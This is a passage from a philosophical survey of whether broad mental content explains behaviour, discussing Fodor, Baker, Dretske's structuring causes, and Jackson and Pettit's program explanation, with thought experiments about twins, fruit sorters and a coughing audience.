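Baker anticipates something like this objection and distinguishes two senses of "winning answer". In one sense, an answer wins if it is correct, whether or not anyone notices. A's answer would then still win on B's show, although A would receive no prize. But this sense brings back the conceptual connection, because if a belief is true of both jadeite and nephrite, and its owner expresses it about a piece of nephrite, the answer is correct by definition.

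In the other sense, an answer wins only if the judges accept it. Baker imagines an international Quiz Show Olympics at which skilled translators work out what each contestant has said. A and B make the same sounds on the same stage, but only A wins. The translators respond to a difference in what the contestants mean, and it is not conceptually necessary that this difference wins A the prize.

Gaukroger examines a similar case from Burge. Oscar and his counterpart are on a spaceship with equal supplies of H2O and XYZ. Chloe, who knows where each man grew up, brings each the liquid he means by "water". Gaukroger objects that Chloe is responding to what she knows about their histories, not to the contents of their thoughts. If the men swapped seats without her noticing, she would bring each the wrong drink. The same objection applies to the translators, who cannot hear any difference between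 A and B and must rely on knowing where each comes from.

This objection seems right, though the twins' histories can still have effects. Oscar's childhood on Earth affects which drink arrives, because Chloe knows about it. But it does so through Chloe's head, not Oscar's, so it cannot help explain why Oscar spoke or why A made the sounds that A made.

Baker's example still weakens Fodor's argument somewhat. Fodor claimed that every difference in causal power must meet his test, and that differences in broad content could not meet it. The Olympics case suggests that they can. But the test is only a necessary condition, so a property may meet it and still not be a causal power. Baker replies that if Fodor insists that broad content is not a causal power in his sense, then properties can be causally explanatory without being causal powers.

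### Planets, siblings and Elvis

Baker's other main objection is that Fodor cannot exclude broad content without also excluding being a planet. If the cross-context test means exchanging two things and seeing whether each does what the other did, then being a planet fails, because a duplicate rock put in the Earth's place would orbit the Sun just as the Earth does. If instead two things differ in causal power whenever they would have different effects in some setting, then A and B differ in causal power, because the translators at the Quiz Show Olympics provide such a setting. Baker tries a third formulation and finds none that includes being a planet but excludes broad content.

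She also points out that three of Fodor's claims cannot all be true: that a thing's causal powers depend only on its local microstructure, that being a planet is a causal power, and that one of two molecularly identical rocks could be a planet when the other was not. Wilson thinks the contradiction arises because Fodor uses "causal powers" in two senses. In the restricted sense, a thing's intrinsic properties fix its causal powers, but then scientists do not classify things only by their causal powers. In the extended sense, causal powers include some relations and histories. Scientists may classify things only by causal powers in this sense, but then there is no reason why twins should always count as psychologically alike.

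Wilson thinks that no test devised in advance could separate the relational properties that are causal powers from those that aren't. Fodor himself imagined a "sibling's disease" that gives a rash to anyone who has siblings. In a world with such a disease, having a brother would be a causal power, so whether it is one depends on the facts. Wilson also argues that few statements about the effects of water-thoughts are conceptual truths. For example, "Stella turned on the tap because she wanted water" is contingent.

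The example of Stella is less damaging to Fodor than it looks, because her twin, who wants twin-water, also turns on a tap. Stella's wanting water has an effect that is not a matter of definition, but her wanting water *as opposed to twin-water* makes no difference to that effect. Fodor's topic was the difference between wanting water and wanting twin-water.

Crawford uses this kind of contrast to defend Fodor's verdict while rejecting his reasons. If a star exactly like the Sun took the Sun's place, the Earth would still move in an ellipse. Being a planet matters to how the Earth moves, but which of the two stars it orbits does not. Similarly, when a fan called Roxanne asks Elvis Presley for his autograph, being face to face with someone who looks like Elvis matters to what she does. Whether he is Elvis, an exact double or a good impersonator does not matter unless she can tell. Crawford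 concludes that psychological laws will include only properties that people can detect. Oscar and his counterpart cannot detect the difference between H2O and XYZ, so they fall under the same laws.

This argument seems better than either of Fodor's tests because it doesn't depend on conceptual truths or on the claim that all causal powers are local. It also lets psychologists classify people by their relations to their surroundings, provided people can detect those relations. Two thirsty strangers with quite different brains will both drink what looks like water, so the twins' identical brains are not what puts them under the same law. But the argument is about what triggers an action at the time. It doesn't explain why a well-digger gets the liquid he wanted, and some philosophers think broad content belongs in explanations of such success.

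### What narrow content would have to be

If Fodor was right about the twins, and psychologists still want to explain behaviour by what people think, they need a kind of content that twins share. In *Psychosemantics* Fodor proposed that the narrow content of a thought is a function from contexts to broad contents. The function for Oscar's "water" thoughts maps Earth to H2O and Twin Earth to XYZ. His twin's thoughts have the same function, and only the context differs.

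Wilson mentions a case from physics that would be a good model for this. Newton's theory separates an object's weight into its mass, which stays the same wherever the object goes, and the gravitational pull of its surroundings. Narrow content would correspond to mass. But Wilson notes that not every relational concept divides this way. For the concept of being a planet, no intrinsic property plays the part of mass. Whether one does for belief depends on whether psychologists can build a theory that uses it.

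The proposal faces Stich's old objection that what replicas share is not about anything. In the sorters, state H's narrow content would be a function that yields "bruised" if the machine's history is in a peach orchard and "mouldy" if it is among plums, but this function does not represent any fruit as bruised or mouldy. Fodor partly admitted the problem. Stich quotes him as calling his proposal, in a sense, a "no content" account of narrow content, though Fodor insisted that it still treated thoughts as having meaning.

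Critics often complained that nobody could say what the narrow content of a belief was, because any ordinary sentence used to report it would have a broad content of its own. Stich thinks that inventing a suitable vocabulary can solve this problem. His main objection is that narrow content would be no more useful than broad content, because psychologists who classified mental states by it could not state many of their generalisations. Yablo also doubts that narrow states group behaviour well.

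Brian Loar's examples, which Egan discusses, give narrow content its best support. In one, someone finds a diary that says, "No swimming today; the water is too rough." The reader does not know whether the writer lived on Earth or on Twin Earth, but understands why the writer stayed out of the sea. Finding out which liquid was in the sea would not improve the explanation. In another example, an Englishman called Paul believes that he has arthritis in his ankles and that he should take aspirin for arthritis. On a visit to Paris he hears of "arthrite", does not realise that it is the same disease, and concludes that he has that in his ankles as well. Only the belief that he has arthritis will lead him to take aspirin, although both beliefs about his ankles are about the same disease.

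Explaining behaviour sometimes requires finer distinctions than broad content alone can provide, as in Paul's case, and sometimes only coarser ones, as with the diary. Neither case shows that the explanation has to use content fixed entirely by what is inside the head. The diary's reader might suppose that the writer was thinking of whatever liquid filled the local seas, which is a relation to the surroundings that a writer on either planet could have. Crawford makes a similar point about twins in general, arguing that the same psychological laws can cover both twins without their sharing any narrow content.

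By 1994, when he published *The Elm and the Expert*, Fodor no longer relied on narrow content, but others have continued to defend it. Segal (2009), in *Keep making sense*, defends it for all concepts except those of particular individuals. Brook and Stainton, in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, complain that Fodor had always made too weak a case for narrow content, since it seems to people that the contents of their thoughts stay the same wherever they are. Even if it does seem that way, this is weak evidence, because if Oscar moved to Twin Earth, he would not notice his "water" thoughts slowly coming to be about XYZ.

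## Dretske: content explains how a system came to be wired

Dretske's reply accepts most of what Fodor wanted to protect, including that twins make the same movements and that their local states are enough to produce them. But someone can know which internal state produced a movement without knowing why that state produces that movement. Dretske thought the reason often depends on how the state was related to the world in the past.

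### Triggers and wiring

Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, imagine being in a friend's house on a warm day when the garage door suddenly opens. The rising temperature bent a metal strip in the thermostat, the strip closed a circuit, and current reached the door's motor. That explains why the door opened when it did, but not why the thermostat operates a garage door instead of a furnace or a doorbell. Perhaps the friend wired the thermostat to the door after finding that an open garage cools the house, or to let the dog out in hot weather, or as a joke.

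Dretske calls the rise in temperature a *triggering cause*, the event that sets off the process now. The friend's rewiring is a *structuring cause*, which arranged the system so that the trigger has this effect. A person could know everything about the triggering cause without knowing about the structuring cause at all.

Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, illustrates triggering and structuring causes with a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are structuring causes. This example could mislead, because two computers with different pasts could have the same hardware and programs, just as the two sorters have the same threshold. If structuring causes were only present arrangements, twins would share them all, and the distinction would not help broad content. Dretske needs to count the earlier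 events that produced the arrangement as structuring causes, since these can differ between twins.

Dretske also had an unusual view of behaviour, which he took to be the process in which an internal state C causes a movement M, rather than M itself. If Clyde pushes Bonnie's arm, the arm moves, but Bonnie does not move it. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, explains the motive for this view. When we ask why my arm rose, we are asking for the cause of an event, but when we ask why I raised it, we seem to be asking about a process that ends in that event. In the sorters, the behaviour is H's opening the gate, not the swing of the gate. A structuring cause explains why H opens the gate rather than, say, ringing a bell.

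### From indication to meaning

The rest of the account has four steps:

1. An internal state C indicates a condition F in the environment.
2. Learning recruits C as a cause of a movement M, because C indicates F.
3. C thereby acquires the function of indicating F, and so comes to represent F.
4. The fact that C indicated F therefore explains why C causes M.

Lockery and Stich illustrate these steps with a rat that gets food for pressing a lever, but only when a light is on. Before training, the rat has internal states that occur when the light is on, but none of them makes it press the lever. Eventually it happens to press the lever while the light is on, and it gets food. Over repeated trials, one of the states that indicate that the light is on comes to cause lever pressing. It would not have done so if the food had not depended on the light. Ludwig adds that Dretske identifies a basic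 desire for a reward with the tendency to form such links when a movement brings that reward.

In Dretske's strict sense, C indicates F only if the probability of F is 1, given C and certain background conditions. This rules out false indication, but a representation can still be wrong because it may fail to perform its function of indicating something.

By this standard, H indicates only the condition that raised the disjunction problem, "bruised, or sound but with a high reading". It does not indicate bruising itself, because some sound peaches also trigger it.

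Rupert explains in *Representation and Mental Representation* how learning is supposed to select one part of such a condition. Suppose someone in a barn has an internal state that occurs when cows are present and sometimes, by mistake, when horses are. Fetching a milking stool succeeds only when there is a cow. The state comes to control stool-fetching because of the cows, so it represents cows. Tuning the peach sorter picks out "bruised" in the same way.

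The sorters are too easy a case for Dretske, because the workers who tuned them already had beliefs and wishes about fruit. Lockery and Stich make the same point about thermostats, which engineers design. Dretske needs cases in which recruitment happens without a recruiter, and Lockery and Stich find the sea slug *Aplysia* a good candidate. The slug pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. More than twenty sensory neurons respond to touches on the siphon. When experimenters paired activity in one of these neurons with a shock to the tail, the gill's response to that neuron grew stronger, but its response to an unpaired neuron did not.

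The connection between neuron and gill existed before training, and learning only strengthened it. Lockery and Stich think this is enough for Dretske, since one neuron gained more control than another because of what it indicated. Rupert also allows other recruiting processes, including the error correction used to train neural networks.

### Whether the meaning comes too late

Ludwig's main objection is that C acquires its meaning too late to have made C a cause of M. Dretske wrote that C acquires "a genuine meaning, at the very moment when" the fact that it indicates F becomes relevant to explaining behaviour. But by that moment C already causes M, because of its earlier indication of F. When the workers were choosing a threshold, high readings correlated with bruises, but no state of the machine yet meant "bruised".

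Ludwig also argues that Dretske's claim makes no sense. On Dretske's account, for C to represent F is for C to cause some movement *because* C indicated F. Suppose C's representing F explains why C causes M. Ludwig argues that it must then also explain why C causes some movement or other, since anything that causes M causes some movement. It follows that C causes some movement because of the fact that C causes some movement because C indicated F. But if the past indication explains why C causes some movement, the fact that it does so cannot be the explanation.

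This argument relies on the principle that whatever explains a specific fact also explains any more general fact of this kind that follows from it. The principle is doubtful. Ann's dislike of apples may explain why she ate a pear and not an apple, but it doesn't explain why she ate anything. Structuring explanations often involve such a contrast. However, the objection about timing doesn't depend on the principle, and it seems hard to answer.

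In comments on an earlier version of Ludwig's paper, Dretske replied that C's representational properties are pointers to the properties that did the causing. Ludwig asks why people would not mention the past indication instead. One answer is that the shorter description is convenient. When we call a red patch of skin sunburn, we say that the sun caused it, and the word is useful even though a lamp could have produced a patch that felt the same. "H means bruised" could likewise be a short way of saying why the workers set the machine as they did.

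This would be less than Dretske wanted. He began from the thesis that reasons explain behaviour by causing it, as Kim explains in *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior* (1991). *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes Dretske's remark that a theory on which meaning is not causally relevant "can be rejected at the outset".

Dretske could try to avoid the problem by leaving recruitment out of the definition, so that C represents whatever it once indicated. Its content would then be the fact that explains its wiring. But almost anything that has lasted for a while has indicated something. The width of a tree ring, for instance, indicates how well the tree grew that year. Ludwig concludes that Dretske must either accept that nearly everything represents something or define content in a way that makes it unsuitable for explaining behaviour.

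Rupert is more sympathetic to Dretske. He says that a state's acquiring its content is the same thing as its becoming connected with certain behaviour, so the process that gave the state its content explains why the connection exists. That may be true, but the content and the connection are then two results of one process, like the smoke and heat of a fire, and it doesn't follow that either explains the other.

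Rupert is answering a different objection, from William Ramsey, who argues that indicators are mere links in a causal chain and don't function as representations. Ramsey points out that indication occurs throughout nature, even in the immune system. Rupert replies that something common can still have a special role in a particular kind of system. Electrostatic forces are everywhere, but biologists still use them to explain how cells transcribe DNA.

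In Rupert's example of a special role, a state responds to a man called John and helps the subject greet him and hand him things. Rupert thinks that if the subject one day says "Hi, John" to a stranger called Tom, it would be overfitting to conclude that the state means "John or Tom", because that theory would match the past data slightly better but would probably do worse with new data.

That is a good reason to treat the state as being about John. But data on whom the subject greets already describe behaviour by its relation to other people. The subject's twin would make the same movements but greet John's double. As an answer to the argument from twins, Rupert's defence therefore has the same difficulties as other appeals to widely described behaviour.

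### Meaning, information and things that happen together

Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, argue in three steps that the real structuring causes are not facts about meaning. They begin by claiming that Dretske's view commits him to implausibly specific meanings. An example that Lockery and Stich take from Dretske shows the difficulty. Monarch butterflies usually taste foul because of a poison in the milkweed they eat. Viceroys look like monarchs but are harmless. Suppose a bird has eaten several foul monarchs, a viceroy or two, and one monarch that contained no poison, and now avoids both species. The state that makes it avoid them might represent foul monarchs, monarchs in general, or monarchs and viceroys together.

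The bird learned to keep away only because of the foul monarchs, so Dretske's formula implies that its internal state represents foul monarchs. Lockery and Stich object with the case of a rat that gets food only some of the times it presses the lever while the light is on. By the same reasoning, the rat's internal state would represent only the flashes of light associated with food, although nothing in the state's mechanism distinguishes them from the other flashes. If the state instead represents whatever triggers it, it can never misrepresent anything.

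In their second step, Hofmann and Schulte argue that even these very specific meanings are not the structuring causes, because facts about the information a state carries are better candidates. This agrees with Ludwig's objection. In the third step, they argue that the structuring causes are facts of co-instantiation, meaning facts about which conditions occurred together, rather than facts about information.

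The sea slug example makes this last step plausible. The slug's connection grew stronger because activity in one neuron coincided with a shock on particular occasions. The workers likewise based their choice only on the peaches in front of them. If high readings had been correlated with bruises in that batch by chance, but not in the rest of the orchard, they would still have chosen 0.6.

A defender of Dretske can reply that luck does not usually produce results like 90 high readings from 100 bruised peaches. The workers kept finding bruises and high readings together because the two were reliably connected, so that connection was also a cause of the tuning, though a less direct one. This seems a good defence of the claim that indication played a causal role in the tuning. It doesn't show that meaning did, because H acquired its meaning only when the workers had settled on the threshold.

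### Wiring without the history

Suppose lightning strikes a scrapyard and by chance assembles a third sorter exactly like the other two. In the peach orchard it would reject bruised peaches at the same rate as the first. But nobody tuned it, so on Dretske's account its state H has no meaning, and no learning history explains why H opens the gate.

This is easy to accept about a machine but much harder about a person. Ludwig imagines someone who has existed for only five minutes and thinks it obvious that we could still explain the person's actions by citing reasons. Some philosophers believe that thought requires a longer history of contact with the world, so Ludwig changes the five minutes to thirty years and requires only that the person did not acquire their dispositions through recruitment.

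Dretske could reply that such a person has no beliefs, however natural it is to describe them as if they had. Ludwig takes how easily we understand the story as evidence against this reply. This evidence is fairly weak, because the newcomer would have the same dispositions as an ordinary person. We could therefore predict their movements correctly by treating them as a believer, even if they had no beliefs.

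The lightning-made sorter might not lack content for long. Rupert's version of Dretske's account covers states that keep their control of movement through learning, as well as states that gain it that way. If the growers noticed that the sorter worked well and therefore left it unchanged, its wiring would persist partly because of what H indicated. A newly created person who learned from experience could acquire contents in much the same way.

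Innately wired behaviour also lacks the right history, and it is more common. Suppose a chick crouches the first time a shadow passes overhead. Dretske held that what an indicator indicates can plausibly explain behaviour only where learning makes use of such indicators. So he could not explain the chick's crouching by what its internal state represents, although natural selection may have favoured crouching because shadows often came from hawks.

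A reason to leave out natural selection is that it might explain why so many chicks crouch without explaining why this one does. If a factory gives each sorter a random threshold and growers scrap the machines that perform badly, the scrapping explains why most of the sorters still in use have thresholds near 0.6. It doesn't explain why any particular sorter does, since each still has the threshold it had when it left the factory.

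*Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology* takes a similar view, arguing that mutations typically cause changes in traits, and that the changes persist because of selection. It also reports Karen Neander's reply that selection does help to cause individuals' traits when it builds up changes over many generations. Suppose the factory copied the surviving sorters with small random changes, and the growers scrapped the worst machines in each new batch. After many rounds, the earlier scrapping would have affected which machines the factory copied, and therefore the new machines' thresholds. Neander's reply seems right about cases like this. If so, Dretske could have extended his account to some innate behaviour, though he would still have had to explain how meaning contributes anything beyond past indication.

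### Content based on resemblance

In *How Does Mind Matter?*, O'Brien argues that Dretske chose the wrong relation between internal states and the world. In a thermostat, the room's temperature causes changes in a metal strip, and the strip's curvature varies in step with the temperature. A strip that warmed and cooled with the room but kept its shape would never switch on the furnace. But if the strip's curvature matched the temperature, it would control the furnace correctly even if the temperature didn't cause the match.

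O'Brien concludes that the correspondence explains what the thermostat can do, and that the causal relation matters only because it maintains the correspondence. Since this kind of correspondence is a form of resemblance, O'Brien proposes that an internal state gets its content by resembling what it represents, much as a map does. A system can use such a state to control its behaviour towards the part of the world the state represents.

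The changing shape of the strip is inside the thermostat and closes the circuit, so the proposal seems to give content a better chance of causing behaviour. But the shape is only one side of the resemblance, and the same changes would close the circuit if they corresponded to humidity instead of temperature. Similarly, higher readings in the sorters may correspond to worse bruises in one place and worse mould in the other. Content can cause behaviour if it is only the internal pattern, but then twins share it. If it is instead the match between that pattern and something in particular outside, the argument from twins applies to it too.

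### Why the gate opened just now

Dretske hoped that reasons and neurons would not compete as explanations because they would explain different things. Neurons would explain why a movement occurred, and reasons why an internal state causes such movements. In *An Argument for a Quasi-Dretskian Approach to Causal Explanation*, Maestrello (2013) calls this a "two explananda" strategy and contrasts it with Kim's principle of explanatory exclusion. Maestrello finds flaws in the strategy but thinks it is valuable for explaining certain events.

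Ludwig, citing Kim, objects that neuroscientists can explain structuring as well as triggering. In the sea slug, for example, they can describe how the shock strengthened the connection. The exclusion problem therefore arises again for explanations of wiring.

Ludwig also reports that Dretske admitted he had not clearly separated the exclusion problem from the problem of how meaning that is not intrinsic to the brain could explain behaviour. In 1991 Dretske agreed that his account should primarily address the second problem. Kim's objection is less damaging to an answer to the second problem, because a full explanation of the wiring has to mention the environment anyway. Lockery and Stich point out that a description of neural circuits will not explain why one rat presses the lever in the light when a genetically identical rat does not. The rats' brains now differ only because the rats had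 different experiences with lights, levers and food.

Ludwig's other structural objection is that the same belief can lead to very different behaviour. Someone who believes you have insulted them may do nothing, return the insult, hit you or plot your downfall. What they do depends on their other beliefs and desires and on their temperament, and it may change over time. If learning recruited C as a cause of M, C's content does not explain why C now causes something else. Dretske could say that learning recruits C for a more flexible role, in which its effects depend on what other states are present. Ludwig doubts that simple rewards could shape such a role, since they act only through what reaches the animal's senses.

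Rupert's discussion of vision suggests that flexible roles are at least common. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles and help a person see a table, which the person may then put a cup on or push against a door to keep out intruders. The example shows that one indicator can contribute to many kinds of behaviour, but not that Dretske's simple kind of learning could produce a state with the role of a human belief.

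Many critics had a simpler complaint, which Figdor discusses in *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003). They thought Dretske had explained why one type of state causes one type of movement, when the question was how content matters each time a particular state causes a particular movement. *Structural causation and psychological explanation* defends the general idea of treating mental causes as structural, on the ground that actions are not bodily movements. Ludwig agrees that raising one's arm is different from the arm's rising, but doubts that someone who asks why you raised your arm wants to know about your learning history.

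Figdor tries to answer the critics by extending Dretske's approach. Dretske denied that behaviour reduces to bodily movement. Figdor argues that a similar non-reductive view of intentional states (states that are about something, such as beliefs) would let their content play a part in each particular case of causation.

Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, also wants content to have a larger role than Dretske claimed for it. Dretske had described the worry that being a belief seems as irrelevant to what a person does as being made in Hoboken is to a brick's breaking a window. He conceded that in any single case, an otherwise identical event without the meaning would have the same effects. Lalor thinks he should not have conceded this, because many actions depend on the agent's ties to the surrounding world. But Figdor and Lalor both need to say what difference the content makes to each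 case. If H had meant "mouldy" in the peach sorter this morning, with the machine and the reading unchanged, the gate would have swung the same way.

Lalor reports an argument by Colin Allen that gives content a more modest role. A forged banknote can buy as much as a genuine one, but perhaps only because the police catch most forgers and most notes are genuine. The success of one forgery doesn't show that people could still buy things if every note were forged. Similarly, a sound peach can put the sorter into H and open the gate, but the machine might never have had its present threshold if high readings had not usually gone with bruises.

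This supports the part of Dretske's account that the objections do not refute. The workers' experience with bruised peaches explains why any reading above 0.6 opens the gate. If high readings had correlated with ripeness instead, the workers would probably have set the machine differently. But the reading at a given moment and the existing wiring are enough to explain why the gate opened then, whatever H means.

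## Jackson and Pettit: content ensures that some cause is present

Jackson and Pettit accept that only the reading and the wiring cause the gate to open. But they hold that a property can explain why the gate opened without helping to cause it.

In one of their cases, a conductor is annoyed at a concert because someone coughed. Fred was the one who coughed, and his cough produced the annoyance. "Someone coughed" doesn't refer to a second cough that also contributed. Yet it is a good explanation, and it suggests something that "Fred coughed" leaves out, which is that the conductor would have been annoyed whoever had coughed. It doesn't imply that someone else would have coughed if Fred hadn't.

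Jackson and Pettit call a property *causally efficacious* if it helps to produce the effect. If Fred's coughing annoys the conductor, Fred's coughing is efficacious, while the fact that someone is coughing only ensures that there is some particular person's cough to annoy the conductor. A *program explanation* cites a property that ensures that some producing cause is present without itself producing the effect. Jackson and Pettit count such a property as causally relevant. The name comes from an analogy with computers, since a machine running a program must have some electrical states or other that produce the right output, even though the program itself does not move electrons.

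Macdonald and Macdonald (2007), in *Beyond Program Explanation*, quote the conditions that Pettit laid down in 1993. In simpler words, a property P programs for an effect of type E if:

1. Anything that has P must also have certain lower-level properties, "maybe these, maybe those", and P does not cause it to have them.
2. All or most of the lower-level properties that could go with P would generally produce an effect of type E in the circumstances.
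3. The lower-level properties that are actually present do produce E.

Jackson and Pettit also use a case from Putnam, which Demeter (2002) retells in *Causal Explanation in the Special Sciences*. A rigid cube with one-inch edges will go through a one-inch square hole in a board but not through a round hole one inch across. A physicist could in principle work out from the particles in the cube and the board that no path takes the cube through the round hole. A carpenter would point out that the diagonal of a one-inch square is about 1.4 inches. The carpenter's explanation also covers a steel cube and a plastic board, which the physicist would have to work out separately.

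In a 1990 paper, Jackson and Pettit argued that properties such as squareness are not efficacious. The cube's squareness could help to stop it only if the forces between its particles also helped. But squareness doesn't bring about those forces beforehand, as one domino knocks over the next, or add to them, as a second person adds to the push on a stalled car. They concluded that squareness plays no part of its own in stopping the cube.

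Very few familiar properties are efficacious by this standard, and perhaps only those of fundamental physics are. Demeter notes that Jackson and Pettit therefore allow the word to be used more loosely, so that neurological properties, for example, count as efficacious relative to mental ones.

### From coughs to beliefs

Jackson and Pettit developed the idea in *Functionalism and Broad Content*, first published in 1988, to deal with broad content. Functionalists hold that to have a belief is to be in some internal state or other that plays the right causal role. If content is broad, what the belief is about depends on the surroundings as well as the internal state. Demeter explains that Jackson and Pettit responded by giving up the claim that the belief's content is efficacious while insisting that it is relevant.

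Suppose Oscar is thirsty, sees a glass and believes that there is water in it. In that setting, having the belief ensures that he is in one of many possible neural states, any of which would make him reach for the glass. The state he is actually in causes the reaching. The belief explains it in the same way that someone's coughing explains a conductor's annoyance when a particular person's cough caused it.

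A purely local explanation would omit how much could have been different without changing the result. If three thirsty people with differently organised brains reach for three glasses, a neuroscientist could trace the signals in each brain without noticing that the cases have anything in common. Someone who knows what the three people believe and want can see the common pattern, and can predict what a fourth thirsty person will do without scanning that person's brain.

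The same is true of the fruit sorters. Suppose the orchard has three makes of sorter. One registers a high reading as a voltage, another as a raised lever and the third as a magnetised ring. Workers tuned all three on bruised peaches, so each has a state that means "bruised" and opens its gate when in that state. Reporting that one machine was at 4.1 volts explains why its gate opened. Someone who hears instead that the machine was in a state that means "bruised" learns less about the mechanism, but can work out that either of the other makes would have rejected the peach too.

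### How one property ensures another

Macdonald and Macdonald find this kind of ensuring mysterious. They read Pettit as treating the belief and the neural state as two separate occurrences, and the natural way for one occurrence to ensure another is to cause it. If the two are a single occurrence, as the Macdonalds propose, neither has to ensure the other. The occurrence of the belief then produces whatever the neural occurrence produces, and Jackson and Pettit's reason for denying that the belief is efficacious disappears. Pettit had already objected that this proposal would make the belief relevant because it is a certain neural state, when the aim was to show that it is relevant because it is that particular belief.

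The coughing case suggests a less mysterious reading of "ensures". Someone's coughing ensures that there is a particular cougher because nobody can cough without being somebody in particular, not because it brings about Fred's cough. Likewise, if functionalists are right, nobody can have a belief without being in some state that plays the belief's role.

A drawback of this reading is that some program explanations become rather uninformative. Pettit's example is an eraser that bends because it is elastic. Its elasticity ensures that it has some molecular structure that lets it bend, but only because that is what elasticity is. The explanation rules out some alternatives, such as that the eraser bent because someone had left it on a radiator, but it doesn't do much more.

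According to Macdonald and Macdonald, Pettit wanted a firmer link between beliefs and actions than a definition. It would be an enormous coincidence if all the neural states that could realise a belief just happened to produce suitable actions, so Pettit assumed that evolution, and perhaps culture, had designed agents to work this way. Macdonald and Macdonald reply that natural selection can favour a property only if it has effects, so it is odd to rely on selection while denying that beliefs produce anything.

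The sorters support part of this reply. The workers tuned them by watching what the gate did, and H acquired its meaning too late to affect the tuning, as Ludwig's objection to Dretske implies.

### Kim's supervenient causation

Kim wrote that Jackson and Pettit's program explanation did not differ substantially from his own earlier account of supervenient causation. Jackson agreed, but Demeter argues that both Kim and Jackson were mistaken. One property *supervenes* on others if it cannot differ unless they do. Kim called x's having F a *supervenient cause* of y's having F\* if F supervenes on a physical property G of x, F\* supervenes on a physical property G\* of y, and G and G\* are causally connected. On this account, F and F\* are connected only because G and G\* are.

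One difference is that Kim's definition concerns only the realiser that is present, whereas Jackson and Pettit's conditions also cover those that could have been present. In the sorters, H covers any voltage between 3 and 5. If the motor that moves the gate started only above 4 volts, half of these voltages would leave the gate shut. A machine at 4.1 volts would still open its gate, and its being in H would be a supervenient cause of the opening, because the voltage of 4.1 both puts the machine in H and starts the motor. But H would not program for the opening, because too many of the voltages that could have realised it would have left the gate shut.

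Demeter concentrates on other differences, the most important of which concerns broad content. Kim held that the properties of a whole depend on the properties and arrangement of its parts. Kim's account therefore does not cover broad content, which can differ between two sorters with the same parts in the same arrangement. Jackson and Pettit need only the weaker claim that there could be no difference in content without some physical difference somewhere in the world, such as the orchard in one sorter's past.

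Demeter also argues that Kim needs a lowest physical level, because otherwise every causal connection would hold only in virtue of another one beneath it. Kim sometimes denied this. Program explanation needs no lowest level, since "efficacious" can be a relative term. Kim also thought that an event has only one complete and independent explanation, whereas Jackson and Pettit accept both the physicist's account of the cube and the carpenter's.

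Kim's main complaint was that relevance without efficacy is not enough. He thought that properties that produce nothing could at most carry information about the causes that do, and that accepting less than a real causal connection would "merely cheapen the idea of causal explanation". This seems too severe, because if squareness only carries information about why the cube got stuck, then most of what carpenters, engineers and biologists cite as causes also only carries information. Anyone who worries that beliefs might merely accompany action should be fairly satisfied to learn that beliefs are as relevant to action as a peg's shape is to whether it fits.

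But the comparison with the peg answers only the exclusion problem, not the argument from twins. A cube's particles and their arrangement fix its shape, whereas two sorters that are identical in both respects can still differ in what H means. Demeter is right that the program model allows for properties of this kind, but it remains to be shown that they ensure the presence of any cause.

### What the surroundings contribute

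Content ensures little by itself. Oscar's belief that there is water in the glass would not make him reach for it if he were not thirsty, or if he thought that someone had poisoned it. The same is true of sorters. Suppose a jam factory that buys bruised peaches uses a sorter whose gate opens only for sound ones. Workers tuned it so that one of its states means "bruised", and that state keeps the gate shut. So whether a state's meaning "bruised" ensures that the gate opens depends on how the machine uses the state.

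Jackson and Pettit can accept this, because Pettit's conditions mention the circumstances. The coughing case also depends on background conditions, since a deaf conductor would not have been annoyed. But once the description of the circumstances includes how the machine uses the state, it is unclear how much the meaning adds to the explanation.

H's meaning "bruised" depends partly on what H does in the machine (N) and partly on the machine's past among bruised peaches (R). N includes the facts that high readings cause H and that H opens the gate, so it ensures that a high reading will put the machine into a local state that opens the gate, whether that state involves a voltage, a lever or a ring. N together with R ensures this too, but so does N together with any other fact. Someone's coughing in a borrowed scarf ensures that there is a cough to annoy the conductor, but the scarf is irrelevant.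 In the plum sorter, N is combined with a past among mouldy plums, and the gate still opens.

So the surroundings do not seem to help ensure that a cause is present when the effect is a movement. They might help if the effect is widely described behaviour, such as the rejection of a bruised peach. Yet H's meaning "bruised" does not ensure that the peach in front of the sensor is bruised, since some sound peaches also put the machine into H. At best it makes a bruise more likely, and Pettit's general statement of the model would allow this weaker relation. Even this depends on where the machine is now, not on its past, since the plum sorter would do just as well in the peach orchard.

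Demeter tries to give relevance more substance by treating causes as events that raise the chances of their effects. A belief and the neural state that realises it could then both be causes, because they might raise the chance of an action by different amounts. Demeter attributes the difference to the surroundings, which help determine the belief's content but not the neural state.

The chances may well differ. Someone who knows only that Oscar believes there is water in the glass should be less confident that his hand will move than someone who knows his exact neural state. But this is because the belief is compatible with many neural states, which would be true even if content were narrow. Demeter's proposal doesn't help with twins, because the chance that the hand will move is the same for both.

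The program model could therefore explain just as much about Oscar's movement with a kind of content that he shares with his twin. Jackson and Pettit argued in 1993 that some content is narrow. They recognised that it is difficult to show this in either of two familiar ways, by finding a sentence of the form "S believes that P" that is true of a person only if it is true of every duplicate, or by showing that a scientific psychology could use only narrow content. Their conclusion is consistent with their earlier defence of broad content, because some beliefs may have broad contents even if others have narrow ones. But the program model fits narrow content better, because with narrow content nothing like R is left over.

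### Too many programs

The borrowed scarf example illustrates a more general problem with programming, which is that its conditions are easy to meet. Adding irrelevant detail to a programming property yields another programming property, and so does removing detail, up to a point. "Someone coughed or a phone rang" programs for the conductor's annoyance. "Something annoying happened" does too, though it explains hardly anything.

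Pettit (2017), in *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, compares programming with the more demanding relation of difference-making. A property programs for an effect if its actual realiser gives rise to the effect and every possible realiser would have done so. It makes a difference to the effect if, in addition, its absence programs for the effect's absence. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, use difference-making against the exclusion problem. They argue that a sufficient physical cause prevents a higher-level property that depends on it from also being a cause in some cases but not in others. Pettit thinks the program model disposes of the exclusion problem more simply.

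Macdonald and Macdonald assume that a programming property always makes a difference, and infer that it would be a cause under many theories of causation. But none of Pettit's three conditions concerns what happens when the property is absent, so a property can meet them without making a difference. If nobody had coughed, for example, a phone might have rung and annoyed the conductor anyway.

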